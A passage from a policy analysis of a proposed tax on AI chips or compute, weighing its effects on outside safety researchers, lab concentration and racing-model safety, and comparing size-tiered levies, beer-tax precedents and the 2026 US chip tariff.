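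In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues think a shortage of human researchers is the bottleneck in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of work by AI agents, which looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model would have reached if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had closed 23 percent after a week of tuning earlier methods. However, when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

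Both studies used problems that a computer can score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks can't be scored this way, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) sees the main bottleneck as turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which ones are worth pursuing. Doubling a group's compute might help little with that work if the group has nobody to judge the results.

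Well-defined problems are therefore likely to be the first where a shortage of compute limits research more than a shortage of staff. Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to require more compute, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Researchers might need many long runs to observe these failures, and a 30-minute trial on one chip would no longer be enough.

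Outsiders would be at a disadvantage in this kind of research even without a tax. If Anthropic's gross margin is 70 percent, an outside group pays more than three times Anthropic's cost for each token. A 9 percent rise in compute costs would narrow the relative gap slightly, since Anthropic's cost would rise by 9 percent and the outsider's price by about 3 percent. The outsider would still do less research than before on the same budget.

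### More time to study each model

The tax could also slow the labs, giving outsiders longer to prepare for each new capability. Whether outsiders would have learned more by the time a capability arrived depends on how far away it was. The earlier formula for a developer with a fixed budget gives a delay of about 0.94 months when the price of compute rises by 9 percent and the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

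Suppose outside researchers with fixed compute budgets complete one unit of research a month without the tax and 1/1.09, or about 0.92, with it. If a dangerous capability is T months away without the tax, and the tax delays it by 0.94 months, they would complete 0.92 × (T + 0.94) units before it arrives, instead of T. They would complete more research with the tax if T is less than about ten months. For capabilities further away, the slower pace of research would outweigh the extra time.

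Testers who buy tokens would benefit for longer, because their prices would rise by less. If those prices rose 3 to 5 percent, testers would get more research done before a new capability arrived than without the tax, provided the capability was less than about 19 to 31 months away. If the labs spent more to keep up, outsiders would gain much less time. With a price elasticity of −0.3, the labs would be delayed by little more than a week, and researchers who rent GPUs would benefit only if the capability was less than about three months away.

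## Whether fewer and larger developers would be less safe

The objection's fifth premise is that a more concentrated field with less independent research would be less safe than the field without a tax. Most economic models of an AI race suggest that fewer frontier labs would be safer, because a lab with fewer rivals has less reason to neglect safety. But these models mostly omit outside researchers and the dangers of concentrated power. A chip tax would also probably affect small users more than the number of frontier labs.

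### A model of compute prices and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled how the price of compute affects safety when developers compete. Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between making its system perform better and making it safe. With y units spent on performance and z units on safety, it produces

performance: p = B × y^β

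safety: s = A × z^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with compute. θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by one percent and the compute spent on safety stays the same. θ is high if more capable systems are much harder to make safe. It can be low or even negative if, for example, customers won't buy a self-driving car that performs well but crashes.

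A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90 percent chance of not causing one. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, and all of them suffer from it. Two developers that each have an s of 9 therefore have an 81 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a fixed prize.

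When the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. A developer that multiplies both uses of compute by c multiplies its odds of safety by c^(α − θβ). Cutting compute means less safety work, but it also produces a weaker system that is easier to make safe, and this second effect is larger when θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1. If a tax makes developers cut both uses of compute by 20 percent, their odds of safety rise by about 5.7 percent when θ is 1.5 and fall by about 5.4 percent when θ is 0.5. For two developers that each start with a 90 percent chance of being safe, the chance of a disaster falls from 19 percent to 18.1 percent in the first case and rises to 19.9 percent in the second. A 20 percent tax on chips would have a smaller effect because it would raise rents by only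 about 7.5 percent.

Nobody knows the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues point out that researchers have studied how safety scales with compute far less than how performance does. They also tested their claims numerically at many parameter values, because the model is too complicated to solve by hand. People who want to slow frontier AI because they fear it presumably think that capable systems are much harder to make safe. On that view, a flat tax makes the labs safer even if it doesn't change concentration. Someone who thinks θ is low has a reason to oppose any tax on compute, flat or not.

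Small users have little effect on this race. A university with a thousandth of the total performance has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, and if it lost a fifth of its compute, the labs would behave almost exactly as before.

### When one developer pays less

Jensen and colleagues also let the price of compute differ between developers. As one developer's price approaches zero, so does the chance of disaster, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can stop racing and use its cheap compute for safety. This result holds only if the prize is fixed. If a developer also values better performance for its own sake, it may keep pursuing it even after its rivals can no longer compete.

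*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the work, warns that safety can be especially poor when one developer is slightly ahead, because those behind may sacrifice safety for performance to catch up. Judging by its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this. In that experiment, human players competed in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development.

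Subsidizing the weaker developer can also reduce safety when θ is high, because narrowing the gap puts both developers under more pressure and both cut corners on safety. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker one, because a wider gap would push it to neglect safety. In simulations where one developer was twice as productive as the other and θ was high, leaving the price unchanged was safer than halving it for one or both developers.

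Under a tax on import values, Google's costs in the earlier example would fall by about 6 percent relative to those of a rival that uses Nvidia chips. That is far too little to end the race. If Google were behind, the tax would bring the two closer together, which is dangerous when θ is high. If Google were already ahead, the tax would widen its lead.

### How many labs are in the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares races with different numbers of labs. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs. A lab goes faster than the group would choose because arriving early improves its chance of dominating the market and because it ignores the losses its haste could cause the others. Both effects grow stronger with each additional rival. However, no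 lab can enter or leave the race in this model, whereas a real tax might persuade a second-tier lab to give up.

| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Months to get through the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

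The probabilities illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the value of a head start until three labs would choose to spend half their compute on capability research. Going from five labs to four changes nothing in the table, because the labs already spend all they can on speed. But if each additional lab adds its own danger, the risk keeps rising up to five labs, the largest number Gan tried.

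Gan also assumes that when a lab leaves, its rivals' compute stays the same. In practice, the rivals would probably rent the chips it gave up. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms still raises the risk, because the firms devote more of it to speed and less to safety.

Their model also gives a reason to worry about a tax, apart from its effect on small users. In the model, extra resources for each firm always bring advanced AI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. In a crowded race, where firms keep going even though they expect the outcome to be bad for them, extra resources make disaster more likely, so a tax should help. With few firms, extra resources can go toward safety work, and a tax could do harm. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that "the answer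 isn't always to tax or restrict resources". She suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of what the concentration objection implies.

An earlier paper by one of the same economists reached a different conclusion about numbers. For Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, a single developer is safest, two are the worst case, and further rivals make everyone more careful. Only the least careful developer determines the risk, so another one adds no danger of its own. With more rivals, a little extra recklessness is also less likely to decide who wins. The incentive to be reckless is proportional to

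(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N)

where N is the number of developers and π is the value of winning to the most reckless of them, measured against the loss from a catastrophe. At a π of 0.1, the incentive falls by about a third between two developers and five. But two developers are worse than three only when π is below 1, meaning that even the most reckless developer would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning.

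In all these models, a monopolist would be more careful than labs in a race, but a chip tax would not create a monopoly. The tax is small next to the yearly growth in the cost of a frontier run, so it would probably remove one or two labs from the race at most, and the models differ on whether that would improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies exits in a related setting, among firms that build on another company's AI. A firm driven out of the market stops investing altogether, and where exit is easy, the remaining firms behave much as they would have if the market had always been smaller.

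### Whether a few labs are easier to oversee

People who prefer a concentrated field also argue that a government can watch five developers more easily than twenty-five. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance (an invented figure) of secretly breaking a safety rule in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with five developers and 40 percent with twenty-five.

A small group may also find it easier to agree on a rule. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, an outside evaluator and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it won't slow the race. In Gan's model, losing one of three labs reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, while a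 binding limit on all three reduces it to 6 percent. If only one lab held back to that limit, the chance would fall to 57 percent. Concentration could therefore help most by making a binding limit on all labs possible.

AI firms also need to know what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm would rather stop when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, but only if its rivals stop too. If the firms can't monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to give in. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that two competing firms can sometimes slow down without government intervention, though this is harder when capabilities are hidden.

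These are arguments for having few frontier labs, not few small users. A startup that can't afford a frontier training run can't break a rule about frontier training, so taking away some of its compute would not make the inspectors' job noticeably easier.

A small number of labs can also be reckless without racing, if they don't pay for the harm they cause. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) starts with a single company deciding whether to release a risky system. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company earns 1 and consumers gain 1 if the system is safe, while the company loses 1 and society as a whole loses 10 if it isn't. In a single period with no chance to test first, the company would release the system if the probability of harm were below 50 percent, but release would benefit society only if that probability were below about 17 percent. Liability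 would have to raise the company's loss from an unsafe system from 1 to 5 to make the company's threshold match society's.

Choi and colleagues find that competition between two companies can lead them to release a technology earlier than is in their joint interest. It can also lead them to release it too late, when each waits for the other to take the risk and reveal whether the technology is safe. Releasing early is more tempting when it brings a lasting share of the market.

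### The case for more developers

Vipra and West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Computational Power and AI* that concentrated compute encourages "toxic competition" among AI firms rather than calming the race, and that cloud companies release products before they are ready to protect their dominant positions. A few companies can hold most of the compute and still race one another, and in Polborn's model the worst number of competitors is two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

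*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns of a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers build nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. If hospitals, banks and government agencies all depend on those systems, one flaw can disrupt them all at once. Corrigan compares this to the faulty CrowdStrike software that disabled computers at airports and hospitals in July 2024. Similar systems might also make racing worse. In Choi and colleagues' model, when two companies' technologies are alike, a company with a safe system is more likely to face a rival whose system is also safe, so it has more to gain from winning customers first.

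Corrigan accepts that large companies have resources that small ones lack, but doubts that large companies should be shielded from competition or regulation. Their interests sometimes conflict with the public's, and Corrigan cites social media companies that played down their platforms' risks to users' mental health. Although a monopolist has less need to rush, it may face less pressure to admit a problem.

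Concentrated power can be harmful even if no system malfunctions. Marciniak describes how a dominant company's terms of service can determine which research is allowed and who gets access to a model. People affected by these decisions may have no way to appeal them or switch to another provider. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the safest outcome is for one developer to leave all the others behind. This counts as a success because, in the model, the winner's prize harms nobody else. Someone who fears a company with that much power could accept the model's calculations and still reject the conclusion that this outcome is safest.

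According to Choi and colleagues, the competition authorities of Portugal, France, the United Kingdom and Japan have published reports on competition in large AI models, but none has systematically examined how competition affects safety.

These arguments count against a chip tax only to the extent that the tax makes compute more concentrated, which is the third premise. If small users keep their share, the tax creates neither a monoculture nor a more powerful company. A startup that lost 8 percent of its compute might run fewer experiments with unusual designs, but it would rarely fail because of the cut.

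### How valuable outside research would have to be

Someone who thinks fewer labs would be safer can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth. Vipra, West and Corrigan give reasons to accept the fifth even if the fourth is false, because a monoculture or an overly powerful company would be dangerous however much independent research survived. Someone who cares mainly about outside scrutiny, and less about the number of labs, needs the fourth premise and also has to show that the lost research is worth more than any safety the tax gains by slowing the labs.

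Jensen and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of what this would take. Labs can use methods that outsiders publish, so suppose that a 1 percent increase in outside research raises A, the productivity of the labs' safety work, by γ percent. Suppose also that outside research shrinks in proportion to outsiders' compute, and that outsiders have a price elasticity of −1. If the labs' elasticity is −e and they cut performance and safety compute equally, the tax makes them safer on balance only if

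e × (θβ − α) > γ

With θ at 1.5 and both α and β at 0.5, the bracket equals 0.25. If the labs cut back as much as outsiders do, the tax does net harm only if γ is above 0.25, that is, if doubling outside research would raise the odds of safety by more than 19 percent. If the labs' elasticity is only −0.3, the threshold for γ falls to 0.075, which corresponds to a rise in those odds of just over 5 percent. If θ is below 1, the tax makes the labs less safe even if outside research is worthless to them.

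The second premise therefore matters directly to safety. If the labs buy almost as much compute as before, the tax prevents some outside research and does little to improve safety, even though small users' share of the world's compute has barely changed.

Nobody has measured γ, and this calculation could be wrong in either direction. It probably overstates how much research outsiders would lose, since many of them are limited more by staff or access than by compute. Labs might also respond to better safety methods by going faster. In Gan's model, a faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit of making safety research more productive.

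But besides supplying methods, outsiders test whether a lab's confidence is justified. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer that overestimates A thinks it needs to spend less on safety than it really does. An outside test that exposes a dangerous flaw could persuade such a lab to spend more, and one convincing result might be worth more than many routine experiments. The formula includes only the quantity of research, so it leaves out the loss if a tax prevents that test.

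## Levies that rise with size

If a flat rate puts too much of the burden on small users, a government could charge large buyers a higher rate. Under a size-tiered levy, the rate rises with the amount of compute a taxpayer buys, owns or uses. This would protect a university that owns its servers, but it might not protect one that rents them, because the company that owns the chips may be one of the largest buyers in the world.

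### Allowances, tiers and cliffs

A tax-free allowance exempts each buyer's first chips from the tax. Above the allowance, marginal tiers apply each rate only to the chips within that tier, as most income taxes do with income. For example, a buyer of $30,000 chips might pay no tax on the first 1,000 it buys in a year, 10 percent ($3,000 per chip) on the next 99,000, and 30 percent ($9,000 per chip) on every chip above 100,000.

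| Chips bought in a year | Tax | Tax as a share of the price | Tax on one more chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| 20,000 | $57 million | 9.5% | $3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | About $8.4 billion | 28% | $9,000 |

A buyer of 20,000 chips pays $3,000 on each of 19,000 of them, or $57 million in total. A buyer of a million chips pays $297 million on those in the middle tier and $8.1 billion on the 900,000 above it.

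With a cliff, by contrast, a buyer that passes the threshold owes the tax on every chip it has bought. If the 10 percent rate had a cliff at 1,000 chips, the 1,001st chip would bring a tax bill of about $3 million. A startup with $30 million could buy 1,000 chips, and a startup with $33 million could also buy only 1,000, because 1,001 taxed chips would cost $33.03 million. The second startup would do better to spend its other $3 million on something else. Marginal tiers discourage growth much less, because the tax stops a startup at 1,000 only if the next chip is worth at least $30,000 to it but less than $33,000.

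Leddy describes a bill from Representative Salinas that would tax data centers' electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. The tax may have a cliff at one megawatt. If it covers all the power that a larger center uses, a center running just above one megawatt all year would owe about $87,600, while one just below would owe nothing.

A tiered levy that exempted every small user would reduce concentration instead of increasing it. On the earlier estimates, a 30 percent chip tax raises the price of renting compute by roughly 7.5 to 11 percent. If the labs paid 11 percent more for compute and small users paid nothing extra, small users' share would rise from 10 to 10.3 percent, even if the labs' price elasticity were only −0.3.

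### When the buyer is a cloud company

A government couldn't apply this schedule at the border. An importer that brings in a million chips may sell them to ten customers or to ten thousand, so the government can learn little from the importer's size about who will use them. It would have to tax the sale to the final owner, or refund importers for chips they sell to small buyers. Either way, sellers would have to report who bought each chip, and the tax would lose some of the simplicity of having few taxpayers.

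A department that bought its own server would then pay nothing. That would help the many academics who have no budget for cloud computing.

Tiers can leave small users who rent chips worse off than a flat tax would. Suppose a university rents 500 chips from a cloud company that buys a million a year. The university's use is well within the allowance, but the cloud company owes $9,000 on each additional chip it buys. That marginal cost affects how many chips the company buys and, once chips are plentiful, how much it charges. A 28 percent flat tax would take the same $8.4 billion from the company but add only $8,400 per chip, so the university would be slightly worse off with the tiers. It would be clearly worse off than under the 20 percent flat tax in the earlier examples. If rents rose by 11 percent for everyone, small users with an elasticity of −1 would end up with 9.4 percent of compute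 instead of 9.6.

The university could look for a smaller cloud. One that buys 20,000 chips pays $3,000 in tax on an extra chip, $6,000 less than the giant. But that cloud might charge the same rent as the giant and keep the difference, at least until small clouds expand enough to push prices down.

The labs could also rent from smaller clouds. If a lab obtained a million new chips through ten clouds that each bought 100,000, the clouds would together owe $2.97 billion instead of $8.4 billion. The labs often rent chips in smaller blocks than that already, so they could easily split their business this way. A levy tiered by buyer could therefore charge 30 percent on a student's GPU and 10 percent on OpenAI's. It might still make chip ownership less concentrated, by favoring small clouds over hyperscalers, without increasing small users' share of use.

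### Charging for use

Legislators could instead tax users by the chip-hour. An allowance of 1,000 chips running all year is 8.76 million chip-hours, and the university's 500 chips would use at most half of that. Spread over five years without interest, the charges of $3,000 and $9,000 per chip become about 7 and 21 cents per chip-hour. Each cloud company would report each customer's hours, and the tax office would add them up across all the clouds so that a lab couldn't claim a new allowance from every cloud it rented from.

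*Position* proposes that cloud companies keep the records for a token tax. These companies already measure use for billing, and *Position* notes that the largest ones log how much compute their customers consume and whether it goes to training or to running models. Reporting this information to the government would be feasible, but it would also give the government a detailed list of who uses AI compute and how much.

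Companies' use of their own chips is harder to measure. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on purchases of data-center compute would encourage large firms to build their own data centers. *Position* has a similar problem with companies that run models on their own machines, and suggests research into chip registries and monitoring built into the hardware. A simpler solution might be to assume that every chip a company owns runs all year unless the company can show otherwise. *Position* proposes a similar rule for tokens, under which a company would pay a standard charge based on average use if auditors can't verify its count.

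A metered levy doesn't fully solve the renter problem either. A startup that rents 5,000 chips to run open models for thousands of customers would exceed the allowance, and a student who bought its tokens might pay part of its tax. Unlike a tax on new chips, the levy would also apply to chips already installed.

Another option is to keep the tax on purchases but give cloud companies a credit for renting to small users. A company that had paid the 30 percent rate would get back about 21 cents for each hour a small user rented a chip. The credit for 500 chips rented all year would be $900,000. The company would report only the rentals it claimed credits for, and each customer would certify that its total use across all clouds was within the allowance.

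During a shortage the cloud company might keep the credit instead of cutting its rents, but the credit would still give it a reason to serve small customers. The main danger is fraud. If a lab disguised its work on 100,000 chips as that of a hundred small customers, the false credits would be worth $180 million a year. The lab and the cloud company could share the money, so neither would have much reason to report the other.

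A third approach is to tax only the largest training runs. If the tax applied only to arithmetic operations beyond the first 10²⁶, four-fifths of the run for Grok 4 would be taxable. On the earlier cost estimate of $460 million, a 30 percent tax on that part would be about $110 million. A few developers would report the number of operations used to train each model, and their cloud companies could check the figures against the hours they had billed. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI provide some precedent for such a threshold, since both used training compute as a rough measure of a model's capability and risk.

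No university would owe this tax, but the tax would also not cover the compute that labs use for experiments and for running their models for customers. A developer might also avoid the threshold by training several smaller models and combining them. And the law would have to specify whether the operations used to train a downloaded model count toward the total of a startup that fine-tunes it. If they did, a company that spent $1,000 on fine-tuning could exceed the threshold.

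| Levy | Who reports | What they report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered use | Cloud companies, and owners that use their own chips | Chip-hours for each user | Outsiders can't easily check a company's use of its own chips |
| Purchases, with a credit for rentals to small users | Chip sellers, cloud companies and small renters | Chips bought, hours rented to small users, and each renter's total use | Large users can pose as small ones |
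| Largest training runs | Developers, with cloud companies as a check | Arithmetic operations behind each model | Experiments and the running of models go untaxed |

The rental credit looks like the most practical of these options for a tax on chips. It requires information about users only when a company asks for money back, and companies tend to keep good records when a refund depends on them. A training-run tax protects small users better, but it does less to slow the labs.

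### Small brewers and beer tax

Beer taxes have favored small producers for decades. *Single Taxpayer Rules for Credits and Reduced Rates* (2023), from TTB, the US agency that collects alcohol taxes, lists the current rates. Brewers pay $16 a barrel on their first 6 million barrels in a year and $18 on the rest, but a brewer that produces no more than 2 million barrels pays $3.50 a barrel on the first 60,000. A brewer that produces 60,000 barrels therefore owes $210,000 instead of $960,000. Before 2018, the reduced rate was $7 and the general rate was $18, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2019).

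The change from $16 to $18 is a marginal tier, but the 2-million-barrel limit is a cliff, because a brewer that exceeds it by one barrel loses the discount on all 60,000 barrels and owes another $750,000. This raises the brewer's total tax bill by only 2.4 percent, or about 38 cents a barrel, so it probably wouldn't deter a brewer with a good reason to expand.

The Brewers Association's *Providing Tax and Regulatory Relief for Independent Craft Brewers* (2026) asks Congress for eight changes to the law, but raising the 2-million-barrel limit isn't among them. This suggests the craft brewers' trade group isn't troubled by the limit, but it's weak evidence that the cliff is harmless, because very few craft brewers come near it.

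Until 2023, British breweries that made up to 5,000 hectoliters of beer a year paid half the normal duty. The percentage discount shrank for larger breweries and ended at 60,000 hectoliters. A brewery that grew from 5,000 to 10,000 hectoliters still saved the same amount of money, because its discount fell from half to a quarter as its output doubled. Some brewers still complained that the system discouraged them from growing past 5,000 hectoliters, where each additional hectoliter began to cost them the full duty. A chip tax with marginal tiers would have the same effect on developers at the edge of its allowance.

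Brewers also face a problem similar to the cloud-renter problem. In an alternating proprietorship, several brewers take turns using one brewery, and each counts as the producer of its own beer. A small brewer can thus get the small-brewer rate on beer it makes with a larger company's equipment. A chip tax could treat a university's rented GPUs the same way. The Brewers Association wants Congress to write this longstanding practice into the statute and simplify its rules, so even brewers who have long used the arrangement find it complicated.

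### Affiliates, contractors and shared clusters

Tiers give a large buyer a reason to split into affiliates. Each new affiliate would get its own allowance and 10 percent tier, saving a top-rate buyer up to $603 million. A company that bought a million chips through a thousand affiliates would pay no tax if it divided the purchases evenly, because each affiliate would stay within its allowance.

Tax law already limits large brewers' ability to get the lowest beer tax rate through smaller related companies. According to the federal regulation on FindLaw, a brewer can't use that rate, $3.50 a barrel, if it belongs to a group of companies under common control that together make more than 2 million barrels. The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB) also treats some companies with no common owner as a single taxpayer if they make beer under a license, franchise or other arrangement. In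 one of its examples, Brewery XY makes 6 million barrels and hires Brewery Z to make another million. TTB counts all 7 million together, so Brewery Z can't use the $3.50 rate on the beer it makes for XY. It can still use that rate on the first 60,000 barrels of its own beer.

A similar rule would make it harder for a lab to spread its chips across several clouds. Suppose a small cloud buys 45,000 chips, 40,000 of them for a contract with a lab already in the top tier. If all 45,000 count as the cloud's own, the tax is $132 million. If the 40,000 count as the lab's, the tax rises to $372 million, and the other 5,000 still get the lower rates. The tax office could apply this rule fairly easily to a five-year contract, but it would have much more trouble with GPUs that change customers every few hours.

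Small and large companies alike would have to do the paperwork. TTB expects a brewer in a shared arrangement to keep a copy of the contract and daily production records that distinguish the shared beer from its own. A brewer claiming the $3.50 rate also needs a certification that the arrangement will stay below 2 million barrels. The Brewers Association calls the rules on combining production ambiguous. It also wants TTB to prove willfulness before denying a brewer the reduced rate, because an innocent mistake can lead to devastating penalties.

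The same rules could affect universities that share a cluster. Ten universities that each bought 500 chips would owe nothing, but if they bought the 5,000 chips together and the law treated them as one buyer, they would owe $12 million. That would penalize the pooling that lets small groups do larger experiments. The law could avoid this by dividing a shared cluster among its members and giving each its own allowance, but it would then also have to stop a lab from inventing members to get more allowances.

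Thresholds on buildings also need rules against splitting. An operator could avoid a tax that begins at one megawatt by putting its servers in several smaller buildings. In August, a committee of the Utah Legislature (2026) heard a definition that would treat buildings under common control as one facility if they operate as an integrated system and share electrical service, cooling or a private network. The definition wouldn't combine separate centers in different towns.

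### Startups with a large investor

Common control is a poor test for AI companies, because large firms often finance smaller ones without owning them. Suppose a hyperscaler invests in a startup that then buys 5,000 chips. Taxed separately, the startup owes $12 million. If the law counts its chips with the hyperscaler's, it owes $45 million. The $33 million difference is more than a fifth of the price of the chips and would give the startup a strong reason to refuse or disguise the investment.

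The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff suggest a data-center tax that looks beyond legal ownership. Its special rules for the largest companies would also apply when such a company has effective control through financing, guarantees or similar arrangements. A chip tax with a rule like this would need to define control carefully. If Nvidia's income guarantees for neoclouds counted as control, all the neoclouds it supports could end up in the top tier together, and the startups that rent from them might pay more.

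A better test might be who has the right to use the chips. A startup's chips would count toward an investor's total if the investor had reserved most of the startup's computing capacity, but not if it had only received shares and a board seat. This test would be less harsh on outside investment while still preventing a lab from buying chips through startups.

### Annual purchases or total stock

The example schedule counts the chips bought in a single year, so each buyer's count returns to zero every January. A lab that bought 500,000 chips at once would owe about $3.9 billion, but it would owe less than $1.5 billion in total if it bought 100,000 a year for five years. Few labs racing against competitors would wait that long, but those near a threshold could easily move an order from December to January.

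An annual count can also be unfair to universities, which tend to replace a whole cluster at once. A university that buys 3,000 chips every five years would owe $6 million each time, but it would owe nothing if it bought 600 a year. Averaging purchases over several years would tax both buying patterns the same.

A levy could instead base the rate on the total stock of chips a company owns. That would favor new companies over established ones. Google would pay the top rate on nearly every new chip because it already owns so many, while a newcomer placing an equally large order would pay lower rates on most of its first 100,000 chips. But the tax office would need to know what every company already owned, which outsiders can now only estimate. It would also have to decide how much an old H100 counts compared with a new B300, and when to remove sold or scrapped chips from the total.

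The Senate staff's August paper suggests special rules for any operator whose data-center assets cost more than $25 billion, and for any customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data-center services. When such a customer uses more than half of a center's services, the operator would have to pay tax on at least a minimum amount based on the center's costs. A large lab that rents everything could therefore trigger the rules without owning any servers, though it might avoid them by using 49 percent of each of several centers. Wyden released draft bill text in October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), so the thresholds may have changed.

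The staff count assets at their original cost, which tax records already contain. This would overstate the computing power of older AI chips. A university could avoid the tax by renting from one of the small local operators that the plan exempts, but not by renting the same hardware from Amazon.

Any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. A developer that had the equivalent of 4,000 H100s and grew threefold a year, as the world's total did in 2025, would pass 100,000 within three years without gaining any share of the world's compute. Congress could index the thresholds to the world's total compute, but it would have to rely on estimates of that total's growth, and the companies that sell and buy the chips hold most of the data.

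### Alternatives to measuring size

Faivre and Cen think most thresholds for AI are brittle. If a law defines a large developer by its model's parameters or training compute, companies can redesign or relabel their systems to fall just below the threshold while keeping most of their abilities. Technical progress may also make the threshold obsolete. A tax limited to AI companies might lead a company to split into several specialized firms.

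This criticism applies less to a count of chips. A developer can cut a model's parameters without making it much weaker, but can't do a million chips' worth of work on a thousand chips. A chip threshold's weak point is how it defines a buyer, but tax officials have more experience with that than with neural networks.

Faivre and Cen discuss several alternatives, including a tax on profits above a normal level. This tax would apply mainly to the companies that gain most from large models, but like any profit tax it would miss frontier labs that lose money. It would also do little to slow the labs, because it would leave the price of an additional chip largely unchanged.

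Another proposal is to tax quantities that are easy to observe, such as a data center's electricity or the use of AI services. This avoids arguments about what counts as a large model, but a single rate per kilowatt-hour is also a flat tax, and a small renter would face the same problem.

The most unusual proposal is that if a firm markets an AI product, the government could tax everything the firm does in its data centers. The firm would then have to choose between paying the tax and giving up the AI label, which would discourage exaggerated claims. For small users, though, this could be worse than a flat chip tax. A startup that needs to call itself an AI company to attract investors would have little choice but to pay, while a large company with many other products could more easily drop the label.

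## Exemptions by buyer or use, and the US chip tariff of 2026

A government could also charge a single rate and exempt the buyers or uses it wants to protect. The United States has done this since January 15, 2026, with a 25 percent tariff on a few AI chips. The exemptions cover research and startups, but also the largest data centers, so hardly anyone who uses these chips in the country has to pay.

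### Choosing what to exempt

With an exemption by buyer, the tax office could check an organization's status once and then let it buy chips tax-free for years, since it already knows which organizations are universities or charities. But some small users have no status to check. An open-source project, for example, may be a group of volunteers in several countries who have never registered as an organization. An exempt university might also use its chips to do paid work for a frontier lab.

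An exemption by use could cover a volunteer's experiments as well as a professor's. But the tax office would have to know how each buyer was using its chips, and a GPU can switch from research to answering customers' questions within minutes. An exemption for safety research would also cover the safety teams inside frontier labs. To help only independent researchers, a law would have to require both an eligible buyer and an eligible use.

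The US tariff is much looser. It has seven exemptions, some based on the buyer and some on the use, and an importer that qualifies for any one of them does not pay the tariff.

### Which chips the tariff covers

President Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation, under a 1962 law that lets presidents restrict imports for national security (*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, Federal Register, 2026). The tariff applies to chips that fall within either of two narrow technical ranges, and to products that contain those chips, such as servers.

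The ranges use two measures. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can move data in and out of its memory. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, a taxed chip has either

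- a performance between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, or
- a performance between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

Approximate figures for four well-known chips show how little this covers.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within a taxed range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No, its memory is too slow |
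| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, it is too fast |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips the tariff covers. The tariff spares the B200 and all faster chips, so it was probably not meant to slow frontier AI.

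The tariff appears to be aimed at trade with China. The law firm White & Case explains the connection in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Trump had said he would allow sales of these chips to China if the US government received 25 percent. A new export rule requires an independent test in the United States before the chips can go to China. The chips are made abroad, so they have to be imported for the test, and the importer then owes the tariff. Importers can often reclaim duties on goods they later export, but the proclamation rules out such refunds for this tariff. White & Case thinks the tariff is unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the United States.

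### What the definitions let through

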